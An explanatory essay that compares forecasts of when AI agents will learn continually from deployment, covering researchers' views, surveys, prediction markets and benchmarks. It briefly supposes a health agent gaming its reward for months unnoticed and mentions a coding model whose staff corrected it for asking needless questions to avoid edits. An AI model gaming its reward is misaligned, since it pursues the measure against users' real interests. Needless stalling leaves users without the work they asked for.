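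In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that experience would become "the dominant medium of improvement" and eventually far exceed the amount of human data that developers use today. Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

These researchers argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Silver and Sutton think a fixed procedure for making synthetic data will not fill the gap, because an improving model will outgrow the procedure. By contrast, an agent's own experience gets more challenging as the agent improves. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, always has an opponent of its own strength.

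Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in software that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short chats. A health agent might follow a person's sleep, exercise and diet for months, and take a step that brings no benefit this week but helps later.

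They also want grounded rewards, which measure what an action caused. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake, whereas the usual method has an expert judge the recipe by reading it. The expert's judgement limits what the agent can learn, because the agent isn't rewarded for a good recipe that the expert underrates.

A single measurement would make a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest two levels of learning. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase that reward, while the user's satisfaction gradually corrects the network. Cursor's staff made this kind of correction by hand when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. They could spot the problem quickly because programmers respond within the hour, whereas a health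 agent might exploit its reward for months before the problem showed in anyone's health.

Finally, the agent would plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym, the health agent could predict how the user's heart rate would change, then correct the model if the real result differed. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained only to imitate human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in terms of gods, and it could have corrected that mistake only by interacting with the world.

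### Whether "experience" means deployment

Silver and Sutton define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. AlphaProof's environment was a piece of software. By number of proofs, 99.9 per cent of its data was experience, but none of it came from deployment. The prediction could therefore come true entirely through RL environments, without any learning from deployment.

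Silver and Sutton's forecast could come true without weight updates after release, because in a footnote they count any adaptation to experience as learning, including adaptation in context.

Still, they want agents to learn in the real world. They write that earlier RL systems mastered games and other closed problems but not open-ended ones, and that streams of real experience will change this. The health agent could hardly learn about its user any other way. The strong form of their prediction therefore comes close to event C, in which deployment supplies more than half of models' gains.

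They give no year, but they call the transition "imminent" and say it may already have started. Twenty months later, the broad version of the forecast is plausibly coming true, since developers now rely heavily on RL environments. The strong version has little support beyond products such as Cursor's.

Silver and Sutton also thought that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was a strong enough foundation. Sutton has since taken a more radical position.

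### What Oak Lab would build

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a Toronto start-up. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" rather than more tweaks, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

The two founders explained their reasoning in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They base it on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

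Sutton therefore called synthetic data "just a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. People would have to work out what training data the drone needs before they could generate it, so human expertise limits what the drone can learn. Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that the newest self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations and fix them whenever they differed from real driving. He did not object to simulators that agents build and correct for themselves, which is close to Patel's idea of dreaming.

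Huang also asked whether the obstacle was the algorithm or practical matters such as privacy and infrastructure. Javed said it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on one example causes catastrophic forgetting, which Cursor avoids by averaging over a large batch of responses from many users. Javed accepts that Tab and Composer learn continually, but most agents have only one stream of experience. He also wants to teach his own copy of a model without competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn.

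Oak Lab's remedy has two parts. The first changes how far each weight moves in an update. In the simplest form of training, every weight follows the same rule:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − α × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with weight i, and α is the step size. Sutton wants a separate step size αᵢ for every weight. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 2. With a shared step size of 0.1, both move by 0.2. If the second weight supports a lot of older knowledge and has its own step size of 0.001, it moves by only 0.002, which preserves most of that knowledge.

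Common training methods scale each weight's updates based on the size of recent gradients, but Sutton wants the system to learn step sizes that improve its future learning. One algorithm he developed for simpler systems increases a weight's step size when successive updates move the weight in the same direction, and reduces it when they alternate in direction.

The second part is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. A network's random starting weights give training many possible features to build on, but Sutton says ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and normal training then shows which are useful.

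Sutton set out the larger design in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. All parts of the agent keep learning, and the agent creates its own abstractions in five steps. For example, a delivery robot might start to detect whether doors are open, set itself the task of opening one, learn a skill for doing so, learn to predict where it will be afterwards, and then plan a route with "open the door" as a single step.

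Javed doubts that anyone could add these algorithms to an existing model, because a model has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. Oak Lab would have to train a foundation model from scratch. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

Sutton hopes to have "massively superior continual deep learning" in "the next couple years", or around 2028. This is a research goal, and a competitive product would take longer. Javed gave five to ten years for a more distant target, a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton defended this forecast by assuming that efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 100-fold in ten years, enough to cut 2,000 watts to 20, but only about 10-fold in five. The early end of the range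 therefore depends on better algorithms as well as better chips.

Neither date is a forecast for event C. Sutton and Javed imagine many minds that share a design but learn different things from their own lives. Developers could copy a mind that had learned well and let the copy keep learning. But as with other customer-specific learning, the general model improves only if somebody merges the results.

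### Sutskever's and Karpathy's dates

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he expects a company to release a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all. He compared it to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. After release, the system would go through a period of trial and error at work. The two men also discussed how copies in different jobs might combine what they learned.

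Sutskever thought that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between late 2030 and late 2045. This is a forecast of event B. If copies pooled their lessons, event C would probably follow soon after, because the system would know little about most jobs when it was released. He thought something was missing mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He had ideas about the solution but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether his range reflects a particular plan.

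Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that useful agents would take about a decade. He meant agents that are something like an employee or intern, so this too is roughly a forecast that event B will happen around 2035. He listed continual learning as one of several missing abilities, along with better use of computers and of images and sound. He based the figure largely on his experience of how long such problems take to solve, and had no single breakthrough in mind.

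His opinion of coding agents changed within months. By early 2026 he was saying that they had barely worked before December but had mostly worked since, and that he now delegated most of his programming to them. He does not seem to have shortened his estimate of a decade, and the two views are compatible, because an agent can program well and still forget what its user told it last week. But coding agents improved much sooner than his general account of agents suggested, and they did so without continual learning in the weights. This is a reason to trust his estimate less for work that resembles programming.

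### A proposal from cognitive science

In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik published a paper on why AI systems do not learn. They argue that people do much of the work of learning for a model, by choosing its data and deciding how to train it. Nobody does this for the model once it is in use, so it stops learning.

They propose a system with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls when to use each. A child learning to stack blocks might watch an adult, try it, see the tower fall and go back to watching. In the proposal, System M would trigger that return to watching based on internal signals, such as how uncertain the system is.

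Dupoux, LeCun and Malik look to biology for a new learning method. Evolution gives an animal a starting design, and the animal then learns within its lifetime. A developer might similarly search for a good initial system by testing how well each candidate learns. This would take a lot of computation, because each test includes a full period of learning. The proposal describes what might be missing but includes no forecast date or working system.

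Investors have begun to fund such alternatives. Fortune (2026) described several new companies pursuing continual learning by other methods, including Adaption Labs, co-founded by Sara Hooker, and Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. The founders gave up senior jobs to start these companies, which suggests that they believe what they say, though they also need to convince investors that the large companies are on the wrong path.

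### What Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect

Three researchers who train models discussed the problem in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). They were John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. They began by discussing the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036.

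Millidge answered that AI might excel at everything people put into a benchmark while some gap between simulation and reality remained, and that continual learning might prove extremely hard. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some general skills. O'Neill asked how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is far, AI systems built with that recipe to do research might be unable to discover its replacement, in which case progress would level off.

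张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, gives their forecasts, counted from September 2026:

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can carry out a complex month-long project with colleagues | About 1 year, with uneven abilities | 3 years | About 1 year, or 2 if it has to use a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
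| AI surpasses top human experts at all cognitive work | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

O'Neill expects AI to handle a month's project by late 2027, but he doesn't expect superhuman ability until 2031 to 2036, partly because so many tasks require continual learning and the use of very long contexts. AI could reach the first milestone before anyone solves continual learning, because a month's work may fit into the context, whereas years of experience in a profession may not.

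The three expected that developers would go from releasing new models every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour. They thought continual learning would really be solved only at that point. This gradual route to event A would require no single breakthrough.

### Whether existing methods need only refinement

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* provides some of the best evidence for refinement. It tests a version of the technique that Patel favours, in which the teacher is given a demonstration of the task as extra context. The method produced higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than ordinary training on the same demonstrations. A single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

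*Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) presents self-distillation as a new paradigm that allows continual learning from arbitrary data, and gives "continuous improvement, forever" as the goal. This line of research has shown models learning only a few skills in sequence, which is far short of that goal.

O'Neill reported worse results from much longer sequences of updates. He said that when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, both ordinary training on examples and on-policy distillation eventually cause catastrophic forgetting. Both findings may be right. If each update destroys 0.1 per cent of an earlier ability, the loss after three updates is about 0.3 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss, but after 500 it is 39 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

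RL preserves general abilities better because it changes the weights very little, but O'Neill added that this also limits how much new knowledge it can teach the model. Millidge described the underlying problem as a conflict between stability and plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In his experience, a model eventually stops improving if developers keep training it, and they have to start again from a new base. This observation is probably the best support for Sutton's view from people who use conventional methods, and continual backprop is meant to solve a similar problem.

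Self-distillation also becomes harder in long tasks. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, writes that in runs where an agent uses many tools, training can diverge and hints given to the teacher can leak into what the student learns. For example, a student might learn to act as if it had seen an error message that only its teacher saw. These look like engineering problems, but nobody has shown that engineering will solve all of them.

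Schulman gave a historical reason to be careful about declaring existing methods inadequate. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people had an intuition that predicting the next word could never produce intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text contribute so little to the total error that noise would drown them out. They thought they needed a better objective, but the simple one worked. He said that many of the most important advances came from kinds of generalisation that nobody had a good reason to expect. Another such surprise is not guaranteed, though, and developers still have not eliminated catastrophic forgetting after decades of work.

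They may be able to work around it, though. A company can store its users' sessions and train each new base model on old and new experience together, so that the new lessons do not overwrite the old ones. Human knowledge accumulates similarly, as each generation starts by learning what earlier ones recorded. If a million copies of a model each worked for a week, their successor could learn from about 19,000 years of experience without any single model learning continually. The company would still have to extract useful lessons from those sessions.

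Whether a new method is needed therefore depends on which event is being forecast. Baseten (2026) considers continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks with a fixed format, such as extracting data from documents, and argues that the cost rises with the range of things a model has to remember. Delayed updates in large batches might be enough for event C. The case for a new method is much stronger for an agent that must learn one office's habits from a few corrections, remember them for years and keep learning.

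## A survey of safety researchers, and all the forecasts on one scale

Most of the forecasts so far come from essays and interviews, and each forecaster had their own idea of what counted as success. In 2026 a group of AI safety writers asked several researchers the same questions. Their survey is part of *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a sequence of six posts on LessWrong.

### Who answered, and what they thought

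Ten people replied, but one asked the organisers not to publish their answers. Five of the other nine gave their names: Nikola Jurkovic of METR, Alex Mallen and Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, and Ryan Faulkner and Evgenii Opryshko, doctoral students at the University of Toronto. Faulkner had also commented on a draft of the sequence, and Opryshko had discussed parts of it with the organisers, so the respondents were not a neutral sample of the field. Every question was optional, and the two most relevant received only seven and six answers.

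The organisers called an agent an effective continual learner to the extent that it keeps making lasting updates during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and keeps its old ones. They asked how likely such agents were to be widespread within three years, or by about 2029. Five of seven respondents put the chance below 50 per cent, and three of those put it below 30 per cent.

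The organisers also asked whether the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. They defined transformative AI as AI that can do, on its own, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Four of six respondents put the probability above 50 per cent, and three of those four put it above 70 per cent. The two results are compatible because the second question is about the order of events and has no deadline. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 could doubt that continual learners will be widespread by 2029 and still be confident that they will arrive before transformative AI.

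The respondents disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest answers 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions. One person expected continual learning to take 10 to 15 years. Another suggested that it might be much closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot of what they learn through common code and saved instructions.

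The organisers described the survey as fairly low-effort. Even if the seven people had been a random sample of safety researchers, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who put the chance below 50 per cent would run from 29 to 96 per cent. The survey therefore shows that some well-informed people are doubtful, but not what most safety researchers think.

Some respondents also had problems with the definition. Everyone rated it at least 5 out of 10, but according to two comments, it seemed to require weight updates and so to exclude a model that writes instructions for itself. Another respondent thought it too loose to support a prediction. The organisers' final version counts lasting changes to the weights, the context, stored memories, tools or the software around the model. Some of the seven may therefore have been forecasting something close to event A, and others event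 B.

### What forecasting platforms and expert panels have asked

A platform with hundreds of forecasters could give a steadier answer, but very few relevant forecasts are available. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, does not appear to have a question on continual learning, though it has asked when an AI will exceed an IQ of 130 and whether one will beat professional human forecasters.

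The closest question put to a large expert panel is in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the answers of 277 experts in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, call each of several weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems. The median answer for "metacognition and continual learning" was 55 per cent, the highest on the list, and the middle half of answers ran from 30 to 70 per cent. The median for long-term memory was only 20 per cent.

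The 55 per cent is a forecast of the share of experts who will consider the problem serious in 2030, not the probability that continual learning will remain unsolved. An expert who is certain that models will still learn poorly, but who expects 45 per cent of colleagues not to think it serious, would answer 55. An expert who is certain that models will have improved a great deal would give the same answer if they expected 55 per cent of colleagues to be dissatisfied still. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar criticism of another LEAP question, arguing that a forecast of what panellists will say differs from a forecast of the event itself.

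The question also combines two abilities, and many of the written answers were about one of them, metacognition, which means knowing what one does and doesn't know. Still, the topic came from the panellists, because according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asked them to name AI's limitations in their own words and built its list from the most common replies. Many experts evidently saw this as a central problem, and one wrote that solving it would need "serious fundamental advances".

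Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, about AGI, METR's measurements and AI's effect on society. It mentions no question about when models will learn from deployment. The panel's AGI dates are not a substitute, because an expert might expect AGI with or without weight updates from deployment.

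A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, comes closer to event A. *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* concerns models near the top of LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. To count, a model must have, before 1 January 2028, a public version that automatically updates its weights during or after sessions, with each update building on earlier ones. Saved notes and weekly retraining do not count, although weekly retraining on users' sessions would satisfy event A. In May 2026 Manifold's traders put the chance of a qualifying model at 57 per cent.

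Only 12 people had traded, though. In December 2025 the same Manifold market stood at 38 per cent, with three traders. The market's creator then made the criteria stricter, which by itself should have lowered the price. A related market, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25 per cent in March 2026, also with three traders. Its title and closing date point to the end of 2026, but its written criteria still give the later deadline, so the traders may have been betting on different events.

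The Manifold market *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* stood at 40 per cent in October 2025, with 12 traders. A yes resolution required a conceptual advance that experts widely accept and publicly available models use. Better in-context learning through larger models would not count.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts from oldest to newest. It leaves out LEAP because the panel gave no date or probability for any of the three events.

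| Who | When made | Event | Date or probability | Mechanism | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A, only if internal research counts as use | Daily updates from January 2027 | Weight updates, mainly on data the company makes or buys | 2027 was the likeliest single year, not the median |
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | C, on the strongest reading | "Imminent", no year | Any, including context | Agents get long streams of real experience |
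| Patel | June 2025 | B | 50% by 2032 | Open, but more than notes | No detailed model behind the date |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | B | 50% by the end of 2028 | Open | AI automates programming by early 2028, then research |
| Lambert | August 2025 | B, in effect | Impressive results by early 2027 | More context and better retrieval | Models keep scaling |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | B, roughly | About a decade | Open | Several other abilities are also missing |
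| Manifold traders | October 2025 | A breakthrough that might lead to A or B | 40% before 2027 | Any new concept | Public models must use it |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | B | 5 to 20 years | Trial and error at work | Models must generalise much better |
| Patel | December 2025 | B | 5 to 10 years | Open | No probability |
| Patel | December 2025 | C | After AGI, which he expected within a decade or two | A central model distils what many agents learn | AGI comes first |
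| Douglas | December 2025 | Unclear | By the end of 2026 | Open | "Satisfying" has no definition |
| Amodei | February 2026 | B | About 50% within one to three years | Perhaps longer context alone | Arrives with much broader AI progress |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | B | Clear within the year | Notes and context | Some human supervision |
| Safety researchers' survey | 2026 | A or B | Five of seven below 50% within three years | Any lasting update | Agents must be widespread |
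| Manifold traders | May 2026 | A, strictly defined | 57% by the end of 2027 | Automatic, cumulative weight updates | 12 traders |
| Patel | June 2026 | C | End of 2027, no probability | Self-distillation, practice in simulations or another method | More an illustration than a forecast |
| Sutton and Javed | 2026 | A step towards B | A better learning method around 2028 | New algorithms for updating weights | A research goal, with models trained from scratch |
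| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill | September 2026 | Part of B | Month-long projects in one to three years | Context may be enough | Abilities may be uneven |
| Patel | November 2026 | B or something equally useful | By 2030 | Whatever automated research finds | AI takes over much of AI research |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | Part of B | During the coming year | Any, without a new underlying model | An agent halves its failure rate after a month's work |

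Nobody in the table gives a probability that event C will happen by a particular date. Most of the precise numbers concern event B.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look, because several are linked to Patel. Kokotajlo, Lambert and Mowshowitz were replying to him. Karpathy, Sutskever and Amodei gave their dates in interviews with him, and he published the discussion among Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill. Patel's idea of a worker who improves over six months has shaped the debate, which makes the forecasts easier to compare, but it may also explain why event B gets so much more attention than event C.

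### How to compare two medians

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event even odds of having happened. In June 2025, Patel's median for event B was the end of 2032 and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028. This four-year gap does not show how much their probabilities should have differed for a particular deadline, such as the end of 2027.

The simplest conversion assumes that the event has the same chance of happening every year, provided it hasn't happened already. If that yearly chance is h, the chance of still waiting after t years is (1 − h)^t. A forecaster whose median is m years away gives even odds of still waiting at that point, so (1 − h)^m = 0.5. The chance that the event has happened within t years is then:

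P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ m)

From June 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 2.5 years. Patel's median was about 7.5 years away and Kokotajlo's about 3.5:

Patel: 1 − 0.5^(2.5 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 21 per cent

Kokotajlo: 1 − 0.5^(2.5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 39 per cent

These figures correspond to yearly chances of about 9 and 18 per cent. On this assumption, both men gave event B less than a 50 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, and their estimates differed by 18 percentage points.

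The same formula converts two other forecasts of event B to this scale, but less exactly, because Amodei gave a range for his even odds and Karpathy didn't state a median. The conversion treats Karpathy's "about a decade" as his median.

| Forecaster | Even odds | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2027 to February 2029 | 35–73% | 68–97% |
| Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | 39% | 66% |
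| Patel (June 2025) | End of 2032 | 21% | 40% |
| Karpathy | About October 2035 | 14% | 30% |

Amodei's range is wide because the formula is very sensitive to the median when it is close. Moving his median from three years away to one doubles his figure for 2027. Sutskever's 5 to 20 years does not fit on the scale because he did not say how likely he thought a date outside that range was.

The survey can be compared by running the formula backwards. A respondent who gives probability p within t years has an implied median of:

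m = t × ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Someone who gave a 30 per cent chance within three years would reach even odds after 5.8 years, or around 2032. The three most sceptical respondents all gave less than 30 per cent, so their implied medians were at least as late as Patel's 2025 forecast. However, they were judging whether such agents would be widespread.

A constant yearly chance poorly describes what either Patel or Kokotajlo believed. Kokotajlo tied his date to automated programming, which he expected only around early 2028, so his real figure for the end of 2027 was probably below 39 per cent. Patel's doubts about the next few years suggest that his yearly chance started low and rose as research accumulated.

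The assumption also oddly implies that the median date is always the same number of years away. If the chance is the same every year, a forecaster learns nothing from waiting. By December 2026, 18 months after his first forecast, Patel's median would have slipped to mid-2034, but he had instead moved it earlier.

If the yearly chance instead grows roughly in proportion to the time since June 2025, the exponent in the formula becomes (t ÷ m)², and the figures for the end of 2027 fall to about 7 per cent for Patel and 30 per cent for Kokotajlo. The medians are unchanged, but Patel's figure is a third of what it was. Readers can therefore infer little about the next year or two from a median unless the forecaster also explains when the chance is likely to rise.

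### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

One survey respondent gave a rare measure of how much the question's wording matters. This person put 40 per cent on widespread continual learners within three years, but would have put about 65 per cent on working prototypes that were too expensive or unreliable for wide use. By the same formula, the implied median falls from about four years to two, even though the respondent's expectations are the same in both cases.

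The choice of mechanism can matter even more. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats the files in which coding agents save their lessons as an early form of continual learning, so by its definition weak continual learners already exist. Patel would not count them, because the model's weights stay fixed. Two forecasters using these different definitions could date "continual learning" to 2025 and 2032 while agreeing about every product released in between.

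Differences in definition probably also explain much of the gap between Mowshowitz's and Patel's forecasts, since a model could meet Mowshowitz's lower standard for an AI video editor years before it met Patel's.

### Disagreements about the world

Even if people agreed on definitions, they could still disagree about whether an agent needs weight updates to learn a whole job. In February 2026, Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.6 would search his earlier projects before starting a new one and recall a data problem from two months before. He saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that required no new architecture. Samuel Hammond argued that a model's stored context already makes it behave as if its weights had changed, but he expected future systems to condense that context into a small weight update between sessions.

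*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* partly disagrees, arguing that models are bad at handling many interrelated facts in their context, which limits how many new insights they can combine without weight updates. The LEAP experts were far less worried about memory than about metacognition and continual learning, perhaps because storing experience is easier than knowing what to learn from it. If so, weight updates would not be enough either, because a model can train on the wrong lesson as easily as it can write it down.

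Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will be gradual. Greenblatt, Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill lean towards gradual progress, while Sutton and Javed think a new algorithm is needed. If progress is gradual, event A could arrive well before B, and people may never agree on the year in which models became able to learn a job. If Sutton and Javed are right, there may be little visible progress for years and then a rapid change. Gradual progress might also speed up later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects the company with the best model to attract more difficult work, learn from the feedback and move further ahead.

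The disagreement that affects the dates most is over whether AI will automate AI research before it learns well on the job. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on that order, and Patel came to agree with it in November 2026. The LessWrong sequence doubts it, and points out that although agents collectively gain research experience much faster than any person, no existing method has made them as good as experienced researchers at carrying a project from start to finish. Four of the six survey respondents thought the first transformative AI would probably be a continual learner. That fits the sequence's view, but it also fits Kokotajlo's, since automated researchers could invent the learning method shortly before transformative AI arrives.

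The order matters for event C as well. One respondent suggested that continual learning might make further capability gains depend on widespread use of AI in society. That would be likely if models learn mostly from customers' work, but less likely if automated researchers come first.

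## Signs that would confirm or refute the forecasts

Six developments would help to show which forecasts are right. The thresholds in this table are judgements, not established standards.

| What to observe | Threshold | Event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer states that it updates a general model's weights from use at a fixed interval | At least monthly, using customers' sessions | A | Cursor has done this for programming models, while leading general models still come out as numbered versions |
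| An agent improves over months at one job more than a fresh copy given the same notes | A 10-point lead on new tasks after six months | B, by way of the weights | Benchmarks cover much shorter periods |
| Copies at different customers acquire different skills | Each copy leads by 10 points at its own customer | B, for one customer at a time | Suppliers offer to retrain specialised models for individual customers |
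| Capability rises between releases without a new pre-release training run | More than half of a year's gain | C, if updating is fast | Unclear, because evaluators usually test fixed versions |
| Spending moves from RL environments to deployment data | More than half of the combined budget | C, but only weakly | Open |
| Terms of service change to permit training on customers' work | Permission by default, including for business accounts | A and C, as a precondition | Open for general assistants |

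*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. It recommends using them to organise repeated assessments and give people a shared vocabulary. That seems right for these signs too, since any of them could mislead, and a lead of 9 points is nearly as informative as a lead of 11.

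### Regular updates to a general model

The best evidence for event A would be a clear statement from a developer that the model's weights change and that customers' sessions are part of the training data. A vaguer claim would not be enough, because a company could truthfully say that its assistant improves every day when only the saved notes or the search tool had changed.

Product names are even less informative. ByteDance has a model called Doubao-Seed-Evolving, but *Continual Learning Exam* tested it with fixed weights, like every other model in the study. The ByteDance model passed 30 per cent of the levels, the second-best result among six models running in the same agent software.

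The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says that developers usually use feedback only to train a separate, later version. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, likewise describes weight changes after deployment as still under research, whereas memory features are already in wide use.

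A developer's silence is weaker evidence than a statement, because a company might update an internal model every night, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, without disclosing it.

### The UK institute's indicator

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, tracks continual learning after deployment as one of eight indicators of progress. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues chose the indicators after a literature review, expert interviews and an internal workshop. Their paper, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, lists insufficient adaptability among the limitations that kept AI from automating mental work on a large scale as of September 2025.

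Some of the experts interviewed for AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. Most of the interviewees expected larger language models to be enough for AGI, so this concern extends beyond researchers who want to replace language models.

AISI suggests watching for techniques that let a model adapt its own weights, especially if they move from laboratory demonstrations into real applications. Its example is Self-Adapting Language Models, or SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

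The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more recent example, still a laboratory result in November 2026, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. The researchers gave the model practice mathematics problems with graded answers and a programming workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

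The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems the model had not seen. But the model undid its edit in five of the eight reported sessions. Gains did not accumulate, because each session restarted from the original weights. Three smaller models either made no edit or made themselves worse. The experiment used practice problems instead of customers' work, so it is not an example of event A.

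Whether AISI's indicator has moved depends on how broadly one reads it. Composer's live training, which Cursor described six months after AISI's cut-off, changed weights in a real application. But Cursor's training system determined how to update Composer, whereas in SEAL and the November experiment the model partly determined its own updates.

### An agent that improves at one job

A good test of learning on the job needs at least three copies of the same model. Suppose that an agent handles insurance claims for six months and testers then give all three copies a new set of claims. With invented scores, the result might be:

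| Copy | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The experienced agent | 80% |
| A fresh copy with the experienced agent's notes | 70% |
| A fresh copy without notes | 50% |

Experience has added 30 points. The notes account for 20 of them, so the other 10 probably come from changes to the weights. If the experienced agent did no better than the copy with notes, that would be evidence against useful learning in the weights, but not against event B, which allows any mechanism. Testing event B requires comparing the agent with a person. If a new employee also improved from 50 to 80 per cent in six months, the agent would have matched the employee at this job, even if its whole gain came from the notes.

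The comparison could be misleading if the developer upgraded the experienced agent's underlying model during the six months. Staff might also have learned to write clearer requests, which would make the agent look better even if it had learned nothing. Testers should use the same model version and the same requests for every copy, and graders should not know which copy did the work.

### The memory score of zero

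The test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) provides a useful baseline. It gives each AI system an AGI score from 0 to 100 per cent by comparing it with human abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested account of human intelligence. One of these abilities is long-term memory storage, defined as the capability to continually learn new information.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) divides its score for long-term memory storage into associative memory (40 per cent), meaningful memory (30 per cent) and verbatim memory (30 per cent). GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three. But both scored 67 for fluency in retrieving stored knowledge, so they could draw on what they had learned in training but could not add to it.

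Chatbots could already look up saved notes about their users when GPT-5 came out, so its score of zero on memory storage does not mean that products kept nothing. The score also doesn't show how close a model is to storing memories successfully, because a near miss and a complete failure can both score zero. Testing GPT-6 in the same way would be the most direct check on whether memory storage has improved. A score well above zero without the help of notes would be evidence of lasting learning, but not of learning a job as fast as a person does.

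### What benchmarks have measured since

Benchmarks published in 2026 come closer to measuring event B because they test whether experience helps an agent do later work. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the two existing benchmarks that AISI mentions, mainly test whether an agent can answer questions about earlier conversations. The newer test is harder because an agent can remember a conversation perfectly and still fail to use it.

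Asawa and colleagues published Continual Learning Bench in June. It covers six kinds of work, each with a hidden pattern for the agent to discover. In one, the agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and must list every channel in use, including those that are silent in the current scan. An agent that remembers earlier scans should do much better than a fresh copy. The benchmark measures the benefit of experience as a share of the possible improvement:

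normalised gain = (score with experience − score without it) ÷ (maximum score − score without it)

If a fresh copy scored 40 out of 100 and the experienced agent scored 55, the normalised gain would be 15 ÷ 60, or 25 per cent. The best real result was 25.4 per cent, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent, so a stronger model did not necessarily learn more from experience, though the two margins of error overlap.

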